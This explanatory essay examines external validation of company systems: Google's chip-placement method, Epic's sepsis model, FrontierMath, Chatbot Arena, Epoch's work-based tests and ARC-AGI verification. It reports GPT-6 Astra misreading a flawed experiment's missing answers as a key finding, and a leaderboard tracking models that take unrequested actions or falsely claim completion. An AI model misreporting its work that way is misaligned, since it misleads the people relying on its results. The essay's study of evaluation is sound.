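### Rebuilding the hidden parts

Google released code for the method, named Circuit Training, in January 2022, but did not release the TPU blocks. It supplied two essential parts, the proxy cost calculation and the simulation that places the clusters, only as compiled programs, which people can run but cannot read. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out what both programs did and rewrote them as open code. They compared their programs' output with Google's on Ariane, an open-source processor design with 133 macros,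 which Google had also used.

This work turned up several differences between the paper and the code. The paper gave the congestion and density weights in the proxy cost as 0.01 each. The code set them to 0.5 and 1.0, and Google engineers advised the group to use 0.5 for both. The code also used starting positions for all the components, generated by commercial software, to group the standard cells, a step the paper had not mentioned.

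Google's release did not include its annealing program, so the group wrote one, following an unpublished manuscript by other Google researchers. It then compared the methods on three open designs, each in two manufacturing processes. Annealing had a lower proxy cost in four of the six cases and shorter final wires in five. Google's method had smaller total timing violations in four. Human experts did better than Google's method on the two larger designs, and Cadence's commercial placement tool produced shorter wires in all six cases.

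Andrew Kahng, one of the group's leaders, was not a neutral party. He had helped to create RePlAce, had reviewed Google's paper for *Nature* and had written the favourable commentary that accompanied it. RePlAce also did fairly well in the 2023 test. The group couldn't run it on the largest design, but it produced shorter wires than Google's method in three of the other four cases. It also had the lowest proxy cost on all 17 older public circuits the group tried. However, the results for annealing, the Cadence tool and the human experts on the three open designs don't depend on RePlAce.

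### Google's objections and the updated study

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the San Diego group had not run the method described in *Nature*. The group answered with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a leading chip-design journal accepted in December 2025.

Goldie and colleagues' main complaint was that the group had skipped pre-training. They likened this to testing a version of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, that had never seen a game. In 2023 Google had not released a pre-trained network, and it stated in its instructions that training from scratch gave comparable or better results. Google released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks in August 2024, and the group then used it on every design. On BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, pre-training cut the final wirelength from 47.8 to 33.2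 metres in one manufacturing process. The complaint therefore had merit, but the four competing layouts of the same design still used less wire, between 23.1 and 28.9 metres.

Another objection was that the group had used too little computing power, with 26 processes collecting experience for the network where Google had 512, and eight GPUs where Google had 16. In its updated study, the group used 256 collecting processes and still used eight GPUs. It cited a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommended the eight-GPU setup and indicated that extra collecting processes only save time. Goldie and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that more GPUs give better layouts, but the largest number tested in that paper was eight.

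They also argued, based on the training curves, that the group had stopped training too early. Google's instructions suggested 200 iterations. The updated study allowed 400 and kept the best layout from the whole run. If a run on one of the larger designs failed to converge, the group restarted it at least twice. Training from scratch still failed on two of the larger test cases. Even with identical settings on the same machine, one run could converge and another could fail to.

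The 2023 designs used 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre processes, which are several generations older than those of Google's chips. Goldie and colleagues considered these processes unrepresentative because wiring becomes congested sooner on newer chips. The outside group added a 7-nanometre process, but one made for academic research. It also converted Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane into a standard format and made copies two and four times as large. Google's files lack the information needed for full routing, so the group could only estimate wirelength for these designs.

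Goldie and colleagues warned that the "massive reimplementation" might have introduced errors. The updated study ran Google's released code and calculated every final proxy cost with Google's compiled programs. It used the rebuilt parts only to guide the annealing search. The last complaint was that the 2023 paper had not been peer-reviewed. This no longer applies, because the updated study went through two rounds of review, and one reviewer independently reproduced its annealing results.

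The group also strengthened the annealing baseline. Its 80 parallel searches now pause nine times, and each time the program replaces the other layouts with copies of the best eight. The new version used a quarter of the processors of the 2023 version and gave similar or better results. The table shows the final routed wirelengths from the updated study, where shorter is better. The 12-nanometre figures are relative to Google's pre-trained network because the factory's data are confidential.

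| Design and process | Google, from scratch | Google, pre-trained | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm (m) | 4.65 | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm (m) | 47.79 | 33.17 | 28.94 | 26.85 | 23.14 | 25.92 |
| MemPool Group, 45 nm (m) | 119.61 | 112.49 | 115.23 | 113.32 | 102.91 | 107.60 |
| Ariane, 7 nm (m) | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
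| BlackParrot, 7 nm (m) | 11.38 | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool Group, 7 nm (m) | did not converge | 27.21 | 26.90 | 26.24 | 23.26 | 24.57 |
| Ariane, 12 nm (relative) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| BlackParrot, 12 nm (relative) | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MemPool Group, 12 nm (relative) | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The Cadence tool beat Google's pre-trained network in all nine cases, and annealing and the human experts each beat the network in seven. Goldie and colleagues had called comparisons with commercial software unfair, because the version in the 2023 test came out after their method and might have built on it. The group testing Google's method therefore ran the Cadence tool's 2019 version on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The resulting layout used 0.88 metres of wire, still 13% less than the layout from Google's network.

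Random variation can't explain the wirelength gap. On the same design, nine runs of Google's method from scratch averaged 1.008 metres with a standard deviation of 0.015, and ten annealing runs averaged 0.898 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Google's pre-trained network had smaller total timing violations than annealing in more than half of the nine cases, but the total ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds across the nine runs from scratch. A better timing result from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, and this includes the timing results in *Nature*, which gave one result per block.

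A critic who rebuilds a system might also run it badly, by accident or on purpose. Google's public files allow a partial check because they include results from Google's own runs on its version of Ariane, the best of which had a proxy cost of 0.787. The San Diego group got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained network, so it apparently ran the method at least as well as Google did. Annealing did better still, at 0.750.

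### A weak proxy

The proxy cost itself seems to be part of the problem. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the layout from Google's pre-trained network had a much better proxy cost than the human expert's, 0.970 against 1.263. Yet the human layout ended up with 22% less wire and smaller timing violations.

The updated study measured how closely the two kinds of score agree by fully routing 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane with low proxy costs. The rank correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was 0.40, which means the layout with the lower proxy cost had the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For total timing violations, the correlation was 0.09, which means the layout with the lower proxy cost did better in about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

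Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since language models learn by guessing the next word. They also objected that the group's similar analysis in 2023 left out all layouts with a high proxy cost. Leaving them out probably lowers the correlation, because with any measure it is easier to tell good layouts from terrible ones than from other good ones. But the method has to choose among good layouts in its final hours of training.

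The group also failed to confirm one of its own findings. In 2023 it reported that the undisclosed starting positions reduced wirelength by 7 to 10%. Goldie and colleagues called that experiment contrived and published a test on one TPU block that showed no benefit. The group's updated study, which used newer code, longer training and a different process, also found no benefit. Google should have mentioned that it used starting positions, but they probably don't explain its results.

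### Tests on Google's own blocks

No outsider has tested the method on the five original blocks or repeated the pre-training on Google's data. The released network partly makes up for this because it is the product of such pre-training. The San Diego group pre-trained its own network on seven flipped or shifted versions of Ariane, but it produced worse layouts than Google's network did. Pre-training on five or more versions of the much larger MemPool Group failed to converge. The researchers couldn't tell whether they needed more computing power or different training data.

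Google now recommends a newer program for placing the clusters of standard cells. The group left this program out of the published comparison because it wanted to test the 2021 claim, so a user of the current software might get better results than those in the table.

Two groups inside Google ran comparisons on TPU blocks and reached opposite conclusions. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind study from May 2020 in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. If Google's method and each tool were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one as lopsided as 15 to 1 almost never.

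This is good evidence if the account is complete, but it is hard to reconcile with San Diego's results. Google's method may work better on TPU blocks, particularly after training on similar blocks. The engineers also considered all the measurements, not just wirelength. Google may also not have tuned the commercial tools well. Outsiders can't check these explanations because Google has not published the layouts, and its licences for the commercial tools forbid it to publish comparisons with them.

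The contrary study is *Stronger Baselines*, the manuscript that San Diego followed for its annealing program. A team that included the Google engineer Satrajit Chatterjee used Google's internal code, 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits. The team gave annealing two more types of move and better starting layouts, and found that it then usually produced better results than reinforcement learning in less time. The team also found that pre-training made little difference.

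Google refused to let the team publish. According to Goldie and colleagues, a review committee concluded that the experiments did not support the manuscript's claims, and simple scripts produced much better reinforcement learning results than it reported. Both sides used data that outsiders can't see, and either may have tested a badly tuned version of the other's method, a common problem with baselines.

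Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued, alleging that the company did so because he had objected to what he called fraudulent claims about the research. He linked those claims to a large cloud computing deal. Google's researchers deny any fraud. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. A California court declined to throw out the case, holding that he had plausibly alleged retaliation. The court didn't decide whether his allegations are true, and they remain unproven.

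### The journals

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. The next day the journal retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his assessment of the work, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*.

A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by Google's researchers, which described the use of starting positions. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor who told them the investigation had found "little that actually needs correcting". The outcome counts in Google's favour on the charge of misconduct, but it is weaker evidence on whether the method is better than annealing, because the addendum contained no new comparison on public designs.

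Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and former professor at the University of Michigan, published the harshest critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argued that *Stronger Baselines* and the San Diego test confirmed each other and that the *Nature* paper did not improve on existing methods. He also alleged selective reporting in the *Nature* paper and suggested that similar blocks might have appeared in both the practice set and the test set. Nobody outside Google can check this last suggestion because the TPU blocks are secret.

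Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues point out that his article disclosed neither this nor his co-authorship of *Stronger Baselines*. The Association for Computing Machinery, which published the critique, has since attached an expression of concern to it and is investigating its content and the transparency of its disclosures. The two studies he compared are less independent than he implied, because San Diego based its annealing program on the other team's description. The wirelengths in the updated study don't depend on his analysis, so none of this affects them.

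### The argument from production use

Google's researchers have consistently answered their critics by pointing to real chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 layouts by their method in three successive TPU generations, plus seven in a Google data-centre processor. The chip company MediaTek has also extended the method for its own use. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the method has produced better layouts, and more of them, with each generation. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would never weaken a multi-billion-dollar project to support a research paper, and write that they had to work for a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust.

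Markov replies that companies often use their own tools even when better ones exist, and that some blocks matter little to a chip's overall speed. That might explain the first ten layouts, but it explains the increase to 25 less convincingly, since the TPU engineers could have gone back to manual layouts if the results had disappointed them.

Production use shows that the layouts met Google's requirements, and probably that engineers preferred them to the alternatives they had. It doesn't show how large any advantage was, or how a well-tuned annealing program would have done on the same blocks. The engineers may also have cared more about saving time than about a few percent of wirelength. For the first production chip, Google used annealing to refine the method's layouts, which shortened the wires by about 1%.

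Markov suggests how both sides could be right. He cites a later paper by Google researchers, in which training the network first on earlier versions of the same block improved the layouts somewhat, while training it first on assorted TPU blocks only saved time. Chip teams revise the same block many times, so a network trained on last month's version may do well inside Google but poorly on a processor designed elsewhere. The *Nature* paper did not describe training on earlier versions of the same block.

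### What a rebuild can and cannot show

The San Diego results are enough for a chip designer deciding whether to adopt the released method. On these designs, annealing and the Cadence tool usually produced shorter wires for much less money. One run of the pre-trained network on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot took 64 hours and cost about $2,100 at the cloud prices in the updated study. Annealing took 11 hours and cost about $36.

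The group never had the five blocks, so its results cannot show that any number in the *Nature* paper is false. But they make it less likely that the method is generally better than older ones, which is what many readers took the paper to claim. As of November 2025, the group knew of no published reproduction from outside Google.

A rebuild is also slow, and the company can always point to remaining differences from the original. Critics can't ignore such objections, because adding pre-training cut the wirelength of one design by nearly a third. The group couldn't test the effect of pre-training until Google released a network, and almost three years passed between its two papers. Google's code changed so much in that time that their results are not directly comparable.

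Google could avoid most of this by running its best internal version on public designs. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, who has compared placement programs for more than 20 years, told Communications of the ACM that everybody in the industry has a "secret sauce", which is why open benchmarks exist. The magazine asked Google for results on public designs and did not get them, according to its later report *Updates Spark Uproar*. Goldie and colleagues note that Google researchers did publish results on one public set of circuits in 2021, and that anyone can run the released code on others. Markov counters that the circuits in that set have only a few macros each.

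Unlike most AI systems, a placement method produces output that outsiders can check without seeing the method. Google could publish the macro coordinates for the six open test cases at 45 and 7 nanometres without revealing any TPU blocks, training data or code. Anyone with a licence for the commercial software could then route the wires and measure them. San Diego's runs of the pre-trained network on those six cases took about 400 hours in total, or roughly $13,000 of computing.

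## Testing company systems on data the company did not choose

The San Diego group had to rebuild parts of Google's method before it could test them. Anyone who can use a finished system can test it without rebuilding it or knowing how it works inside. A hospital can compare a program's warnings with what later happened to its patients, and a researcher can put questions to a chatbot and mark the answers. This is called external validation, and the company cannot pick cases that favor its system.

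### A sepsis alarm at four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic kept the model proprietary, but the hospitals had the scores and knew which patients developed sepsis.

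Andrew Wong and other researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine in 2021, and more studies followed elsewhere. They generally found the model poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so the model did slightly worse than guessing in one place and ranked five pairs in six correctly in another. Other Epic products showed a similar pattern. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which covers five models,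 found lower and more variable AUCs in real hospitals than Epic had reported.

A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), suggests some reasons for the gap. The first model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could get credit for a case the doctor had spotted first. Epic had also judged the model against labels that did not come from clinical criteria.

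Epic released a revised model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a different type of model that uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and is trained by each hospital on its own past patients. Epic staff told Wong's team in a Microsoft Teams meeting that the model's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. The team then tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits, including 7,401 that involved sepsis, at four health systems.

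| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUC, counting each visit once | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

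This time Epic's figure held up. One site came in just below its range and two came in above it.

A hospital can't tell from the AUC alone how many false alarms its nurses will get. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases, a share called the *sensitivity*. About 41 of 1,000 visits at Michigan involved sepsis, and the alarm caught 25 of them. It also went off for 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163 people. Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients therefore had sepsis, the 13% in the table. MetroHealth had a better AUC than Oregon but a smaller share of correct alarms, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

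The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If staff check each alert for sepsis in the next 12 hours, they will find one case for every 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts, but the remaining ones are no more accurate.

The last row of the table matters because the 60% doesn't cover all sepsis patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

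Outside testers also have to choose a measure, and their choice can change the result as much as a company's can. For the same model and the same patients, Emory's AUC was 0.90 when each visit was counted once and 0.76 when every 15-minute score over the whole hospital stay was counted separately. The first figure might matter more to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the second to a nurse who has to answer each alert.

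The alarm may also have helped confirm its own predictions. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alarm might prompt doctors to do both. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals installed the new model, which suggests this effect was small.

The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two large referral centres, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses. Even the cut-off score doesn't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital therefore has to run its own test, even if Epic reports its figures honestly. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original.

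### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, tested o3 in April 2025 and got a lower score.

The two tests differed in at least three ways. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released, given it more computing power, and used a different set of questions. Both scores could therefore be correct. Nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much of the gap came from each difference, because that would have required running the earlier version on Epoch's questions with the same computing power. People who wanted to use o3 had more reason to rely on Epoch's score, which was for the released model, though readers who wanted to know what OpenAI's technology could do at its best might reasonably have preferred OpenAI's.

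OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had access to questions from it, which were kept private to prevent contamination. That access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions, but readers had to trust the company not to have used them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Latent Space, a technology publication that had early access to the model, gives a more exact figure of 97.6%. Epoch has declared the tier saturated. A new model can improve on 98% by at most 2 percentage points, so the tier can no longer measure much progress.

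### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each AI model a strength $\pi$ and assumes that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

Arena scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

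Although the public writes the prompts, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some AI companies could choose which of their results to publish and could collect far more of the prompts than others. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models with a smaller sample of votes they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Some models in this smaller sample had made-up names, and the researchers worked out which company each belonged to.

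Meta had 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for images, 43 in all. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and the researchers found none from academic labs. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped, and Arena did not guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

The researchers tested how much a second attempt helps by entering two identical copies of one of their own models without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other companies' models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap this size is not unusual. But a company allowed to publish only the higher score would gain four places by luck, and the luckiest of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also entered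 two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, in which case the company would be right to release the better version.

Private testing also gives a company data. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Other developers could use the data Arena publishes or request 20% of the data on their own models. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all prompts and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In December 2024, Arena promised to show models at consistent rates. But over the next three months, some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, appeared in more than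 3.3%.

The prompts are useful because people keep asking similar things. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, with a different share from Arena for each. They compared each copy with a Meta model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Meta's model | Score on MMLU |
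|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the score on the 57-subject benchmark MMLU fell slightly. This shows that a model can become much better at Arena's prompts without becoming better at everything. For some users that would be a real improvement, since Arena's prompts are things people actually asked. The experiment was small and used one type of model, and it doesn't show that any company trained its models this way.

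The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticises, and that they started the study because Arena seemed to be showing their own model too rarely. It accepts that companies can have good reasons to test privately, such as trying out a model before its release. It recommends that Arena publish the score of every variant, including those a company abandons, and limit the number of variants each company can test at once, for example to three.

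### Epoch's own work as a test

A tester can also keep companies from preparing for a test by using work that the tester needs done anyway. Epoch did this in the autumn of 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in the first round Epoch gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch listed what it would expect from an employee's work on each task and scored each model on the share it achieved. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work that fell short. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding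 about those models. An ordinary benchmark that checks only the final answer could easily miss this kind of mistake.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and its staff graded the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch calculates from many benchmarks.

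Two models can get the same overall score while being good at different things. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index (166 to 164) but trailed it by three on software engineering. Benchmarks also favour tasks a computer can mark, and Epoch's work includes many decisions about what is important or easy to read.

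The 17-point gap between the two models is still weak evidence about work in general, because it comes from so few tasks. Suppose the November round had 11 tasks, like the October one, and the gap varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% interval would then run from about 0 to 34 points. Having hundreds of items on the grading lists would not narrow the interval much, because the items all come from the same few tasks.

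The average also doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If a tester drops tasks once models can do them, the average stays low even as the models take over more of the work.

Another outside test from the same month put the models in a different order. The research firm SemiAnalysis built 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, with the help of 14 data suppliers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. The two results can both be right, since a research group and a law firm need different things. A buyer with unusual work would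 learn more from testing the models on a few dozen of its own tasks than from either ranking.

### Certified scores on hidden questions

Grading work by hand is impractical for most users, so a trusted organisation can run one test for everybody. The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests in which a model has to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. Companies like to quote their ARC-AGI scores when they launch products or raise money, but they may use different problem sets and prompts, so the scores are often not comparable.

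*Announcing ARC Prize Verified* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation tests a company's model on problems the foundation keeps secret. The foundation follows a published procedure and posts the result on its official leaderboard with a badge. It recognises no other scores as verified. A panel of academics, initially four professors, audits the procedure.

Testing a system on data the company did not choose removes several of the problems with a company's own test. The company can't leave out awkward questions or change the definition of a correct answer, and it doesn't run the test itself. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the benchmark, it had stronger evidence than its own word. It could quote Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that the model had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels.

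Readers can't tell from a badge how many earlier candidates a company tried on the public ARC problems, or how much work it put into preparing for this type of puzzle. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the foundation also has to send its secret problems there, as Arena does with its prompts. The company can promise not to keep the problems. An ordinary connection can't enforce that promise, though secure hardware might.

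Secret questions are also harder to check for mistakes. If a public test's answer key is wrong, somebody will probably notice. Epoch now reviews other groups' benchmarks, and Mantell and Stewart report that it recently looked at eight, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. Only the people who hold a secret test's questions, or auditors they let in, can review it this way.

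### Who pays for the test

Most organisations that hold private tests take money from the companies they test. Bansal and Maini raised this conflict of interest early, in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2024). They pointed to Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and also ranked their models on secret questions. A company in this position has a reason to write tests that favour its customers.

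Bansal and Maini also argued that the ranking could be biased even if everyone acts in good faith. If the same experts write the training data and later grade the answers, a model trained on their data will tend to write in the way they like. Bansal and Maini simulated this with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two groups of experts. Each model wrote 10,000 answers, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions.

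The copy that learned from GPT-4o won 50.7% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 39.1% when Claude was. Changing the judge moved the result by nearly 12 points, even though neither judge had shared any test questions. Human experts might have less consistent tastes than a language model, so the effect could well be smaller in practice. Maini also worked for DatologyAI, itself a training-data company.

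Arena has become a large business since *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. It began selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies in September 2025, and by June 2026 this service had annualized revenue of $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The same report describes a new Arena leaderboard that ranks models by how often they take actions nobody asked for or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that the world needs to check for such behavior.

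Arena could not easily change millions of visitors' votes unnoticed, but it does decide how often each model appears, how many private variants a company can test and when to remove a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that these rules favoured large companies, which are also the most obvious customers for paid evaluations. This doesn't show that Arena bends its rules for them. It has a strong reason not to, because nobody would pay for its evaluations if its rankings lost their credibility. But that risk best deters bias that outsiders can detect, and the researchers spent months collecting data to find the private variants.

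The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't sell evaluations, but five AI labs have donated to the development of ARC-AGI-3, a test on which labs compete. All five have agreed to the foundation's standard testing policy, and the foundation says donations do not affect its testing or scoring. The academic panel gives outsiders some reason to believe that, although the foundation chose the panel's members.

Such payments may be impossible to avoid entirely, since good tests are expensive and AI companies have most of the money and the greatest interest in testing. Bansal and Maini suggest that test holders publish their financial ties to the companies they rank and separate the staff who sell data from the staff who run tests. Readers can also compare results from several test holders with different customers. If a model does well only on tests from a company that sold training data to its developer,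 they have reason to be suspicious.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Wong and colleagues checked whether Epic's revised model was better than its first one, a comparison that is rarely possible with a company's system. When the four health systems switched their alerts to the revised model, they kept the first one running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients.

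The AUC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the revised model's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients the first model flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the revised one. The revised model did better at every site and on every measure, so outsiders could confirm that Epic had improved its product without seeing how either version worked.

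Each hospital had tuned the revised model on its own patients, while the first model used the same weights at every hospital, so some of the gain may come from local tuning rather than from the revision itself.

People can compare public chatbots in a similar way as long as the company keeps the old version available. The leading OpenAI model averaged 65% in both of Epoch's rounds, while the leading Claude model's score rose 17 points between October and November. If the tasks and grading standards were the same in both rounds, OpenAI's update brought no visible gain on this work.

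When the baseline is private, an outsider can test only the new system. Suppose a company announces that errors on internal traffic fell from 5% to 3%, and a customer tests the new system on its own requests and finds errors on 6% of them. That is useful to know, since it is twice the announced error rate. But the customer can't tell whether the claim of "40% fewer errors" holds for its requests without knowing the old system's error rate on them. The old system might have made errors on 10%, which would make the claim correct, or on 6%, which would mean there was no improvement.

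Most customers can manage without a comparison between a company's old and new systems, because they can test the systems on sale today and choose among those. For everyone else, the company could provide that comparison without publishing code or user data by letting a few outside testers use both systems for several weeks after the launch.

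## Companies' own experiments on their products and infrastructure

A company that keeps its old system running can compare it with the new one on real users. Large internet companies do this routinely, and some run thousands of such experiments at once. The results can be very good evidence, but only for people inside the company. Hidasi and Czapp call online tests of recommenders "inherently not reproducible" because very few researchers have access to live systems.

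### How an A/B test works

The usual experiment is an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version of a product. Suppose a shopping site wants to know whether a new recommender gets more clicks:

1. The site chooses a metric, here the share of visitors who click on a recommendation, and decides how long the test will run.
2. Software assigns each visitor at random to the old version (A) or the new one (B), and shows them the same version whenever they return.
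3. Both versions run over the same days.
4. The site compares the two shares and calculates a confidence interval for the difference.
5. It launches the new version if the whole interval is above zero.

If each version gets a million visitors, and 50,000 click with the old one and 51,000 with the new one, the gain is 0.10 percentage points, or 2% in relative terms. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 points.

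Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the two groups of visitors, and the interval allows for those. If the site had instead switched everybody to the new version in December, Christmas shopping might explain the extra clicks. If it had let visitors choose, the most eager shoppers might have picked the new version.

The method can still fail if the groups affect each other. On a holiday rental site, a better recommender might lead its users to the best rooms and leave worse ones for everybody else, which would exaggerate the gain.

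### What the result leaves open

The test shows that B beat A, but engineers may have neglected A for years. A reader also has to trust the choice of metric. Clicks can rise while sales fall, and a company that records dozens of metrics usually announces one or two. Eppo, which sells software for A/B tests, warns that short experiments often overstate the long-run effect because users respond to novelty. It also says that new features occasionally interact, and that when they do, they tend to cancel part of each other's gains.

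### Why launched features look better than they are

Choosing the luckiest of many candidates inflates its score, and a launch threshold has the same effect even if the company tests each feature separately. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner’s Curse*, gives a formula for the bias, using Amazon's A/B tests as the application. If a feature's true gain is $\Delta$, the standard error of the test is $\tau$ and the company launches when the measured gain exceeds $k$, then the average measured gain among launched features is

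$$\Delta + \tau\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{k-\Delta}{\tau},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution.

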